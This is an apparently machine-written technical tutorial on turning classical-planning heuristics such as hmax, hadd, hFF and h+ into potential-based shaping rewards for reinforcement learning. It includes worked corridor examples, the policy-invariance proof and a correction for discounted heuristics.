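# Classical-planning heuristics as dense shaping rewards for reinforcement learning

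## Sparse goal rewards and potential-based shaping

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal, given a symbolic description of what each action does. Reinforcement learning approaches the same kind of problem by trial and error. An agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Planners have long used heuristics, which are quick estimates, computed from the symbolic description, of how far a situation is from the goal. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for reaching the goal has no such estimate, and it may try actions for a very long time before it receives a reward it can learn from.

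Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, turned standard planning heuristics into extra reward. Each step gains reward if it reduces the estimated distance to the goal and loses reward if it increases that distance. The idea is safe because Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already worked out which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

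### From a planning task to a decision process

The usual language for planning tasks is STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. A STRIPS task consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is simply the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and the goal is a set of facts that must all be true at the end. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), add effects add(a), delete effects del(a) and a cost, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. The agent may apply a in state s when s contains every precondition, and the next state is

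s' = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, s without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

When a robot hand moves blocks on a table, picking up block A has three preconditions: A is on the table, nothing is on top of A, and the hand is empty. The action adds the fact that the hand holds A and deletes all three preconditions. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from such delete effects, because one action can delete a fact that a later action needs. Many heuristics start by ignoring delete effects, a simplification called delete relaxation.

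A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that ends in a state containing every goal fact, and h*(s) is the lowest cost of any plan from s. Finding h* by listing states is feasible only in toy problems. Just forty facts allow about a trillion combinations, and Gehring and colleagues point to planning problems whose solutions take well over 1,000 steps.

A Markov decision process, the formalism used in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor. A STRIPS task supplies the first three directly. The states are sets of facts, the actions are the STRIPS actions, and transitions are deterministic, so each action leads to its s' with probability 1. However, the formalism requires every action to be possible in every state, which is not true of STRIPS actions. A common fix is to let an inapplicable action leave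 the state unchanged. Gehring and colleagues instead let their agent choose only among applicable actions, because an agent acting at random would otherwise spend much of its time on actions that do nothing.

Three more notions complete the vocabulary. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a later reward counts: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its worth. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts in s and follows π:

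V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

### Two rewards, both sparse

A planning task comes without a reward function, so someone has to choose one. Gehring and colleagues describe two usual choices.

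The first gives a reward of 1 for the move into a goal state and 0 for every other move. Without discounting, a plan of 10 steps and a plan of 1,000 steps therefore have the same return. A policy's value in a state then depends only on the probability of reaching the goal from there, as *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) points out for a task of this kind. With discounting, shorter plans have higher returns, since a plan of n steps has a return of γ^(n−1).

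The second choice is the step-penalty reward, which gives −1 for each action until the agent reaches the goal. Without discounting, the optimal value of a state s is −h*(s), so the best policy follows a shortest plan.

The step-penalty reward gives the agent a number at every step, but it is always the same number. Suppose two runs of 200 steps both miss the goal, one by a single action and the other by a wide margin. Each collects −200, or 0 under the first reward, so the agent cannot tell which run was better. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that nothing guides the search until the agent first reaches the goal by chance, and even then it still has to work out which of its many actions deserve the credit.

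An agent that chooses actions at random is unlikely to reach the goal in a long task. If every state has four possible actions and only one sequence of 20 actions leads to the goal, the agent succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

Gehring and colleagues' secondary reason for preferring the step penalty is that it encourages the agent to try new actions. If the agent initially values every state at 0, any action it tries turns out worse than expected, which pushes it towards actions it has not tried yet. This makes the search more thorough but does not guide it towards the goal.

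### Paying for progress

The obvious remedy is a bonus for every step towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a given place. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus while riding towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the way back.

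In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 theorem, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four states in a row with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move left or right gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. The direct route from the left end is therefore worth −3 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 to every move right between the four states raises this to 106. But a move right followed by a move left now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Without discounting, the agent can earn more by repeating this pair forever than by taking any route to the goal.

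Discounting limits the return from the loop, but that return can still exceed the return from reaching the goal. In Klassen's example with γ = 0.99, shuttling forever returns about 51 and the direct route about 103, so the bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so an agent that maximises its return never reaches the goal.

### The shaping formula

The trouble with the bicycle was that retreat cost nothing. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as one reason why early shaping experiments went wrong: where departures carry no penalty, it pays to revisit the same rewarding area many times. Ng and colleagues' construction takes back on the retreat what it paid on the advance. Choose any function φ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward r(s,a,s') by the shaped reward

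r(s,a,s') + γφ(s') − φ(s).

Klassen gives the four states in the row potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. With γ = 1, a move to the right between the four states still earns an extra 3, but a move to the left now loses 3. Shuttling back and forth therefore yields a net reward of −2 per round, the same as without any bonus. Shaping raises the return of the direct route from 97 to 106 and that of a route with one detour from 95 to 104. Every other route from the left end to the goal also gains 9.

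For a planning task the natural potential is φ = −h, where h is a heuristic. Again without discounting, suppose an action lowers the heuristic value from 7 to 6. Shaping adds 1, which cancels the step penalty, and the agent receives 0. An action that raises the value from 7 to 8 brings −2. So the reward separates promising actions from unpromising ones at the first step of the first run, long before the agent has seen a goal, and this is the sense in which the heuristic makes the reward dense. (The "potential heuristics" of the planning literature are a different thing: they estimate cost by adding up a numerical weight for each fact that is true in the state, and they have nothing to do with reward.)

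### Why the ranking of policies survives

The Klassen example generalises, and the proof is short. Take an endless run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with γ below 1 and a potential that stays within fixed bounds. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γφ(s₁). They cancel. The same happens between the second and third brackets and all the way along, so that after T steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

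γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero while φ(s_T) stays bounded, and the total tends to −φ(s₀). Every state in between has dropped out. Whether the agent went straight to the goal or circled for a thousand steps first, shaping contributed −φ(s₀). (A run that stops after finitely many steps keeps the other end term, so the theorem then needs a condition on the potential of the last state, which Grześ supplied.)

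Since this holds for every single run, it holds for the average over the runs that a policy produces. Write V̂ for values under the shaped reward. Then for every policy π and every state s,

V̂^π(s) = V^π(s) − φ(s).

The term φ(s) does not depend on π, so the difference in value between any two policies in state s is the same under the original and shaped rewards. Optimal policies therefore stay optimal, and any other policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before. Shaping also shifts the value of every action available in s by −φ(s), so the best action in each state does not change.

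This argument holds for any φ, however inaccurate. The optimal policy stays the same whether φ is a heuristic full of errors, a random number assigned to each state, or a good heuristic with its sign reversed.

With discounting, shaping rewards do not sum to zero around a loop, a point that is easy to get wrong and that Bahrpeyma (2026) treats carefully in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that leaves s and returns after L steps has collected (γ^L − 1)φ(s), which is positive when φ(s) is negative, as it is for φ = −h. With h(s) = 10, γ = 0.99 and a two-step loop, this is about 0.2. The agent still gains nothing overall, because the loop delays the shaping reward from the rest of the run. That reward would have been worth −φ(s) = 10 had the agent gone on from s at once, but it is worth only about 9.8 after the two-step delay, a loss that exactly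 offsets the reward collected in the loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best. A naive bonus can be harmless in a particular task, as Klassen's was at γ = 0.99, but only someone who already knows the task's rewards and transitions can be sure.

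In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) give the general form of the loop problem and then measure it. Their naive bonus, max(0, φ(s') − φ(s)), rewards each rise in potential by its full amount and does not penalize falls. Rises and falls cancel around any closed loop, so the total bonus is half the total absolute change in potential, which is positive whenever the potential varies along the loop.

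They tested this on two navigation tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agent had to find the single opening in a wall, or in a line of deadly lava, and reach the far corner. Each run trained the agent for 3 million steps with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly. Both forms of shaping used straight-line distance to the goal. None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned the task, and their policies went in loops in nearly every test episode. With the same distance in potential form, 17 of 20 runs reached the goal in at least a tenth of their final tests. Only the form of the bonus differed, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

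### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem identifies which policies are best under the shaped reward, but it doesn't bound how long an agent takes to find one. Bahrpeyma distinguishes the question of whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to solve, and observes that theory has much more to offer on the first. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a preprint on potentials supplied by a language model, warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount because it steers exploration away from the useful part of the state space.

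The most favourable potential is φ = V*, which makes the shaped value of every state under an optimal policy 0. In a deterministic task, the shaped reward for an action becomes r + γV*(s') − V*(s), which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. Anyone who had V* would not need to learn, so the practical advice is to approximate it, and Ng and colleagues did so with a distance heuristic. As Klassen describes the experiment, the agent had to cross a square grid from corner to corner with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials of this sort substantially reduced learning time. For simple learners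 that keep a table of values, shaping with a fixed potential amounts to using φ as the initial estimate, so a good estimate plausibly saves work.

Later evidence is more mixed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar got quite different results from two potentials, both in the exact form that the theorem covers. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other used the length of the shortest path around them. They scored each run by the area under its success curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeds from the start and 0 for one that never does. On the lava task, with the agent seeing a 7 × 7 patch of the grid, the average score was 0.56 without shaping, 0.84 with the shortest-path potential and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant there, but it was clearer when they repeated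 the comparison with a 5 × 5 view. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with either view.

Even with the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs on the wall task with the 5 × 5 view never learned, whereas all ten unshaped runs did. This evidence is limited because the difference in average score was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, the agent had no memory and saw only a small part of the grid, and the cause of the failures is unknown.

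Still, it bears on a common argument for shaping. Müller and Kudenko argue that an inaccurate potential can only reduce the gain in learning speed and does not risk a worse final policy. This is true for a learner with unlimited time and enough exploration, and it is a real advantage over rewards that can change the optimal policy. But training budgets are finite, and those three runs had no working policy after 3 million steps, even though shaping had not changed the optimal one.

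## Delete relaxation and the cost estimates built on it

The potentials in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids were distances on a map, and someone had to know that distance was the right thing to measure. A block-stacking task has no map, but a planner needs only the task's symbolic description, and one program can produce a heuristic for any STRIPS task. The heuristic has to approximate the true cost h*, because finding h* means solving the task itself. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that STRIPS planning is in general PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and no known algorithm solves every STRIPS task in polynomial time.

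A common way to estimate the cost of a planning task is to simplify the task, here by delete relaxation, and use the cost of the simplified version. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes HSP, a planner built on this idea.

### Facts that stay true

The delete relaxation of a planning task keeps the facts, the initial state, the goal, and each action's preconditions, add effects and cost. It replaces every set of delete effects by the empty set, so that applying action a in state s leads to

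s ∪ add(a).

Under delete relaxation, a fact that has become true stays true. A truck that drives from one city to another is then in both cities, and a hand that picks up a block is both holding the block and empty.

The rest of this section uses the example of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 2. Cell 0 has two buttons and cell 4 has one, and the goal is to press all three. The agent can move to a neighbouring cell, which adds the fact that it is in the new cell and deletes the fact that it is in the old one. Pressing a button requires the agent to be in the button's cell, adds the fact that the button is pressed and deletes nothing.

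From the start, the agent can walk left twice, press two buttons, walk right four times and press the last button, which takes nine actions. Going right first also takes nine, and no plan is shorter, so h* = 9.

In the relaxation, the agent walks left twice and presses both buttons, but it is still in cell 2 as well as in cells 1 and 0. It can then move from cell 2 to cells 3 and 4 and press the last button. This plan has seven actions, and no relaxed plan is shorter, because the agent must reach four new cells and press three buttons. The lowest cost of any relaxed plan from s is h+(s), so here h+ = 7. The relaxed plan leaves out the two moves from cell 0 back to cell 2 that a real plan needs.

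Every real plan also works in the relaxation. If we run the same plan in both versions of the task, they start in the same state, and after each action the relaxed state contains every fact in the real one, perhaps along with facts that real actions deleted. STRIPS preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, never false, so each action is still applicable in the relaxation and the goal holds at the end. The cost of the cheapest relaxed plan, h+, therefore never exceeds the cost of the cheapest real plan, h*, which makes h+ admissible.

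A similar argument shows that h+ is consistent, meaning that it is 0 at goals and never falls by more than the cost of the action taken. If action a leads from s to s' in the real task, then in the relaxation it leads from s to a state that contains every fact in s'. A relaxed plan for s can therefore start with a and continue with the cheapest relaxed plan for s', so h+(s) ≤ cost(a) + h+(s').

### Any relaxed plan, or the cheapest one

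Finding some relaxed plan, or showing that none exists, takes polynomial time. The procedure starts with the facts that are true in s, applies every applicable action, keeps all the resulting facts, and repeats until no new facts appear. In the corridor, the first round adds the facts that the agent is in cells 1 and 3, the second adds cells 0 and 4, and the third adds the three pressed buttons. Every round but the last adds at least one new fact, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of facts. If all the goal facts have appeared by the end, the actions applied form a relaxed plan. If not, no relaxed plan exists, and so no real plan exists either.

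The plan found in this way may contain many useless actions. The course notes *Delete Relaxation* point out that its cost is not an admissible estimate, because the plan need not be optimal. Computing h+ requires finding the cheapest relaxed plan, which is NP-hard. Bonet and Geffner note that this follows from the set-cover problem. Suppose an office needs speakers of ten languages and wants to hire as few people as possible. Each candidate is represented by an action with no preconditions, whose add effects are the languages that the candidate speaks, and the goal is all ten languages. No action deletes anything, so the shortest relaxed plan is the smallest set of people who cover the languages, and a fast method for computing h+ would solve every set-cover problem fast.

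Approximating h+ is also hard. Betz and Helmert (2009) proved in *Planning with h+ in Theory and Practice* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time admissible heuristic can guarantee even a fixed fraction of h+, such as a tenth, on all tasks. This holds even if every action has a single precondition and a single add effect.

Such worst cases need not occur in practice. Betz and Helmert also found polynomial-time algorithms for h+ in four standard planning domains, including Blocksworld (stacking blocks) and Gripper (a robot carrying balls between two rooms). In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, computing h+ for arbitrary reachable states remains NP-hard, although a polynomial-time method can approximate it within a constant factor. Each of these algorithms works in only one domain, so a program that must handle any task needs an approximation that is faster to compute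 than h+ itself.

### Costs of single facts: hmax and hadd

Bonet and Geffner estimate the cost of each fact separately and then combine the estimates. Write c(p) for the estimated cost of making fact p true from state s. Then

c(p) = 0 if p is true in s, and otherwise

c(p) = min over all actions a that add p of [cost(a) + c(pre(a))].

If no action adds p, the minimum is infinite. The formula also needs a cost for pre(a), which is a set of facts, and there are two common choices:

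- hmax uses the largest cost in the set, c(P) = max of c(p) over all p in P;
- hadd uses the sum, c(P) = sum of c(p) over all p in P.

The heuristic value of the state is c(G), the cost of the set of goal facts. The same rule, maximum or sum, applies to the goal and to the preconditions of every action.

The algorithm for computing the costs starts by setting c(p) to 0 for the facts that are true in s and to infinity for all others. It then goes through the actions repeatedly. Whenever cost(a) + c(pre(a)) is lower than the current cost of a fact that a adds, it replaces that cost with the lower value. It stops when nothing changes. Bonet and Geffner describe this as a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. It runs in time polynomial in the number of facts and actions.

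At the start of the corridor task, being in cell 2 costs 0, being in cell 1 or 3 costs 1, and being in cell 0 or 4 costs 2. Pressing a button costs one more than reaching its cell, so each of the three goal facts costs 3. This gives hmax = 3 and hadd = 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

The maximum is a lower bound because reaching a set of facts costs at least as much as reaching its costliest member. With unit costs, hmax is the number of rounds the relaxed agent would need if it could perform any number of actions in each round. It leaves out all the work that does not lie on the longest chain, so it counts only one of the three presses the agent needs.

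The sum treats the facts as if the agent had to achieve each of them from scratch. Both left-hand buttons require a walk to cell 0, so hadd counts that walk twice. This error alone would always make hadd too high, but hadd also leaves out the walk back, which is the basic error of the relaxation. At the start, each error is two steps and they cancel, so hadd = h* = 9 is a coincidence.

hmax can underestimate the true cost by an arbitrarily large factor, and hadd can overestimate it by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, if there are ten buttons, all in cell 0, and the agent starts in cell 4, the true cost is 14, for four moves and ten presses. Each button on its own costs 5, so hmax is 5 and hadd is 50. Adding buttons and lengthening the corridor can increase both factors without limit.

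### An explicit relaxed plan: hFF

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF avoids the double counting by finding an actual relaxed plan and counting its actions, so an action that serves two purposes counts once (*The FF Planning System*, 2011; first published in 2001). FF extracts the plan in a forward and a backward phase.

1. Run the rounds described above until all goal facts have appeared. Label each fact with the round in which it first appeared, with 0 for facts that are true in s.
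2. Put each goal fact on a list for its own round.
3. Start with the list for the latest round. For each fact on it that no chosen action has achieved yet, choose an action that added the fact in that round. If there are several, take the one whose preconditions have the smallest sum of labels.
4. Put each precondition of the chosen action on the list for its own round, unless it is true in s or already achieved. Mark everything the action adds as achieved.
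5. Go on to the list for the round before, and continue down to round 1. The value of hFF is the total cost of the chosen actions.

At the start of the corridor task, the facts that the three buttons are pressed each have the label 3. Extraction chooses the three press actions, which require the agent to be in cell 0 and in cell 4. Cell 0 goes on the list for round 2 only once, although two buttons need it. Extraction then chooses the moves into cells 0 and 4 for round 2, which require the agent to be in cells 1 and 3. It chooses the moves into cells 1 and 3 for round 1. The total is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 actions, the same as h+.

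In this corridor hFF equals h+ in every state, because there is only one sensible way to reach each cell. Elsewhere hFF can exceed h+, because it chooses an action for each fact without checking whether a slightly longer route to that fact would also help reach others. Suppose an agent has to light three lamps. It can light each lamp in two actions, by opening that lamp's box and flipping the switch inside. It can also unlock a control room and turn on a panel, after which each lamp takes one command. Lighting all three lamps takes six actions with the boxes and five with the control room. Lighting just one takes two actions with its box and three with the control room, so extraction chooses the box for every lamp and hFF = 6, while h+ = 5. If nothing in the task has delete effects, h* is also 5, and hFF exceeds the true cost.

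The definition also leaves some choices open, so two programs that both compute "hFF" may give different values for the same state. Betz and Helmert stress that hFF is ambiguous because its value can depend on how a program breaks ties between equally good actions. The selection rule also varies. Wissow and Asai (2023), in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning*, define hFF using another heuristic h, such as hadd, and pick for each fact the action a with the lowest cost(a) + h(pre(a)).

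### The corridor from start to goal

The table follows the agent along the plan that visits the left-hand end first.

| Actions taken | Cell | Buttons pressed | h* | h+ | hFF | hmax | hadd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 (left) | 1 | none | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 (left) | 0 | none | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 (press) | 0 | one left | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 (press) | 0 | both left | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
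| 5 (right) | 1 | both left | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 (right) | 2 | both left | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 (right) | 3 | both left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 (right) | 4 | both left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 (press) | 4 | all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true cost falls by 1 at every step. h+ and hFF stay at 7 for the first two steps, even though both belong to an optimal plan. Until a button is pressed, the relaxed agent has to reach the four cells other than its own, wherever it stands, and then press three buttons. The real agent also has to retrace its walk to whichever end it visits first, which adds two steps from the start, one from cell 1, and none from cell 0. These extra steps account for the whole difference between h* and h+ in these rows.

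hmax moves in the wrong direction, from 3 up to 5, while the true cost drops from 9 to 7. It depends only on the most expensive goal fact. Once the agent steps left, that is the button in cell 4, which gets further away with every step. Pressing the buttons in cell 0 does not change hmax either, because the far button still costs 5. Once it is the only one left, no work remains to be shared or overlooked, and all the estimates are exact.

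hadd matches h* in every row, but only because of the plan chosen for the table. With no button pressed and the agent in cell c, hadd counts c steps too many for the second walk to cell 0, and it leaves out the walk back from the nearer end, which is c or 4 − c steps, whichever is smaller. In cells 0, 1 and 2 the two errors are equal. In cell 3 they are not. The right-hand button costs 2 there and each left-hand button costs 4, so hadd is 10. The real agent can step right, press, walk left four times and press twice, which is 8.

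hadd makes the opposite error, an underestimate, when the agent is in cell 2 after leaving the left end with only one of its buttons pressed. Each end now has one button left, at a cost of 3, so hadd is 6. The true cost is 8, because the agent must walk to one end, press the button there, walk the whole corridor and press the other. hadd no longer counts any walk twice, but it still omits the walk back from the first end to cell 2.

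So hadd is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true cost, even in a task this small. It also changes very differently along the two optimal plans. If the agent goes right first, h* falls steadily from 9 to 0 as before, while hadd takes the values 9, 10, 11, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0. It rises on the first two steps, though both are correct, and later falls by 2 at a time because each step to the left brings two buttons closer. A reward based on changes in hadd would therefore differ between two equally good plans.

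### The same errors in benchmark tasks

Betz and Helmert computed h+ with a special program for each domain and compared it with the true cost and with hmax. These are the values for the initial state of some of the larger tasks they solved:

| Domain | h* | h+ | hmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 47 | 33 | 2 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 28 | 7 |
| Logistics | 42 | 42 | 6 |
| Satellite (scheduling observations) | 29 | 29 | 3 |
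| Miconic (an elevator) | 99 | 99 | 3 |

The Gripper task is much like the corridor. A robot with two hands has to carry 16 balls to another room. It must pick up and drop each ball, which takes 32 actions, and walk between the rooms 15 times, because it can carry only two balls at once. The total is 47 actions. In the relaxation it walks once and is in both rooms from then on, so h+ = 32 + 1 = 33. hmax uses only the ball with the highest estimate. Picking it up and walking across are each estimated at 1, and dropping it adds 1 to the larger of the two, which makes 2 for any number of balls. hadd gives 3 for each ball and 48 in total. This is close to the true 47 for the same kind of reason as in the corridor, since hadd counts one walk per ball, or 16, and the real robot happens to need 15.

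In the Logistics, Satellite and Miconic tasks in the table, h+ equals the true optimal cost at the initial state. The accuracy of h+ therefore depends heavily on how much of the work in a domain consists of restoring facts that earlier actions deleted.

hmax is low throughout, and this has practical consequences. When Betz and Helmert used both heuristics in A*, a standard search algorithm that finds optimal plans, one Blocksworld task required the search to expand 13,215 states with h+ and 3,840,589 with hmax. They conclude that the weak results of earlier admissible heuristics of this family came mostly from poor approximation of h+ and not from the relaxation itself. Bonet and Geffner likewise found hmax almost useless in Gripper.

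By contrast, hadd did well from early on despite its errors. At the 1998 planning competition, HSP used it to solve 82 of the 140 tasks in the first round, while the three other planners in its track solved 63 or 64 each. However, HSP often took longer or found longer plans. A planner that only has to find some plan can work with inaccurate estimates if they usually rank better states ahead of worse ones.

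### Bounds, running time and the model

According to Helmert and Röger's *Planning and Optimization* (2025), hmax and h+ are admissible and consistent, while hFF and hadd are neither. The corridor shows that hadd is not consistent, since it falls from 8 to 6 when the agent steps from cell 3 to cell 2 with only the right-hand button pressed. The corridor gives no such example for hFF, but the lamps show that hFF can exceed the true cost. Whether an estimate is above or below h* will matter for learning, because an admissible heuristic becomes an optimistic potential.

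The estimates are also ordered. In every state,

hmax ≤ h+ ≤ hFF ≤ hadd,

provided that extraction for hFF picks the actions that hadd rates cheapest. With the original rule based on rounds, the last inequality can fail. Suppose a goal fact has two possible sources: an action with five preconditions, each of which takes one action to achieve, or a chain of three actions. The five preconditions are all available after one round, so the fact first appears in round 2, and extraction chooses that route at a cost of 6. For hadd the chain is cheaper, and its value is 3.

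With unit costs, all four are 0 exactly at goal states. They are infinite exactly in the states from which even the relaxed task has no solution. An infinite value therefore proves that a state is a dead end, but some dead ends can have finite values.

Every estimate except h+ takes polynomial time per state. To compute the labels that hFF needs, Hoffmann and Nebel keep a counter for each action and increase it whenever one of the action's preconditions appears. The action becomes applicable when its counter reaches its number of preconditions, so the program never rescans the whole list of actions. The backward phase adds one pass over the chosen facts.

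A heuristic that takes polynomial time to compute can still be slow if a program recomputes it for every state. Bonet and Geffner report that computing hadd took more than 80% of the running time of their forward-searching planners. On the 15-puzzle, with the hardware of the time, these planners generated fewer than a thousand states per second, while a specialised solver generated several hundred thousand per second on the larger 24-puzzle. Searching backwards from the goal let them compute the costs of facts only once, from the initial state, and made generating states six to seven times faster. A reinforcement learning agent acts forwards, so it cannot avoid the recomputation this way. But the shaping term alone requires only one new evaluation per step, since the agent already has the value of the state it is leaving.

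Each of these computations requires the current state as a set of facts, the goal, and the preconditions, add effects and costs of all actions. None requires the delete effects, because the relaxation discards them. Gehring and colleagues therefore assume that the agent has the symbolic model during both training and testing. An agent that receives only camera images, or can only try actions in a simulator, cannot compute h+ or its approximations until someone writes or learns such a model.

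## Converting a cost estimate into a potential

The simplest conversion is to change the sign of the heuristic, φ = −h. With the step-penalty reward and γ = 1, the shaped reward for a move from s to s' is then

−1 + h(s) − h(s').

In the corridor, the plan that visits the left-hand end first earns these rewards:

| Action | hadd | h+ | hmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 (left) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
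| 3 (press) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 (press) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 to 9, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The totals agree with the telescoping sum. The nine step penalties contribute −9, and shaping adds the estimate at the start minus the estimate at the goal, where the estimate is 0. The totals are −9 + 9 = 0 for hadd, −9 + 7 = −2 for h+ and −9 + 3 = −6 for hmax. On an optimal plan, the total equals h − h* at the start, which is the error in the heuristic's estimate there.

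With hadd, the individual rewards for going right first are −2, −2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. An agent that judged the two directions by their first steps would prefer to go left, although both directions give the same total. With hmax, a first step in either direction earns −2, while an action that changed nothing would earn −1.

### Why −h* is not the optimal value

Planners add up costs without discounting, but most reinforcement learning algorithms discount. In a classical planning task an agent can loop forever, and with γ = 1 the value of doing so is −∞. Gehring and colleagues therefore state the invariance theorem for γ below 1, or for tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. In *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025) could set γ = 1 because they worked on temporal planning,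 where actions have durations. Their search space is a tree without loops, and they stop every run at a fixed depth.

With γ below 1, an optimal plan of n = h*(s) actions collects a penalty of 1 now, γ one step later, and so on up to γ^(n−1). Call the sum of these penalties S. Multiplying S by γ shifts every term along by one place, so S − γS = 1 − γ^n, and

V*(s) = −(1 − γ^h*(s)) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and h* = 10, the optimal value is −(1 − 0.349)/0.1 = −6.51. The potential φ = −h* is −10, so a learner with a perfect heuristic would still have to learn a correction of 3.49. The correction grows with distance. At h* = 50, the optimal value is −9.95 and the potential is −50, so the correction is 40.05.

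Gehring and colleagues remove this mismatch by applying the same conversion to the heuristic. An estimate of h stands for h future steps that cost 1 each, so its discounted version is

h_γ = 1 + γ + … + γ^(h−1) = (1 − γ^h) / (1 − γ),

and the potential becomes φ = −h_γ. They print the sum with t running from 1 to h, which would multiply the result by γ and give 5.86 in the example. But the first penalty arrives undiscounted, so the sum has to run from t = 0 to h − 1. The closed form in their paper is the correct one.

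Discounting heuristics in this way has a precedent in planning under uncertainty. In *Extending Classical Planning Heuristics to Probabilistic Planning with Dead-Ends*, Teichteil-Königsbuch, Vidal and Infantes extended classical heuristics to discounted decision processes because, in their view, tasks with possible dead ends require discounting.

When the estimate falls from h to h − 1, the old value is h_γ(h) = 1 + γh_γ(h − 1), writing h_γ(n) for the discounted value of an estimate n. The shaped reward is then −1 − γh_γ(h − 1) + h_γ(h) = 0. With a perfect heuristic, φ now equals V*, and each optimal step earns exactly 0 for any γ. More generally, a move from s to s' earns

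(γ^(h(s')+1) − γ^h(s)) / (1 − γ).

This is positive if the estimate falls by more than 1, zero if it falls by exactly 1, and negative otherwise. The signs match those in the undiscounted corridor. With γ = 0.9 and h+, the first two steps of the corridor plan each earn −0.9^7 = −0.48, and the other seven earn 0.

### The reward for doing nothing

The discounted form also removes an unwanted incentive. Some actions are applicable but change nothing, such as pressing a button in the corridor that is already pressed. Under φ = −h, the shaping term for such an action is −γh + h, so the action earns

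−1 + (1 − γ)h.

With a reward of −1 per step and φ = −h, an action that leaves h unchanged earns a shaped reward of −1 + (1 − γ)h. This is positive once h exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. With φ = −h_γ, where h_γ = (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ), the same action earns −1 + (1 − γ)h_γ = −γ^h, which is negative for every finite h.

The table gives the shaped rewards at γ = 0.9 for actions that lower the estimate by 1, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 1.

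| Estimate h | Potential | Closer | No change | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −h | 0.40 | −0.50 | −1.40 |
| 5 | −h_γ | 0 | −0.59 | −1.12 |
| 10 | −h | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 10 | −h_γ | 0 | −0.35 | −0.66 |
| 20 | −h | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 20 | −h_γ | 0 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| 40 | −h | 3.90 | 3.00 | 2.10 |
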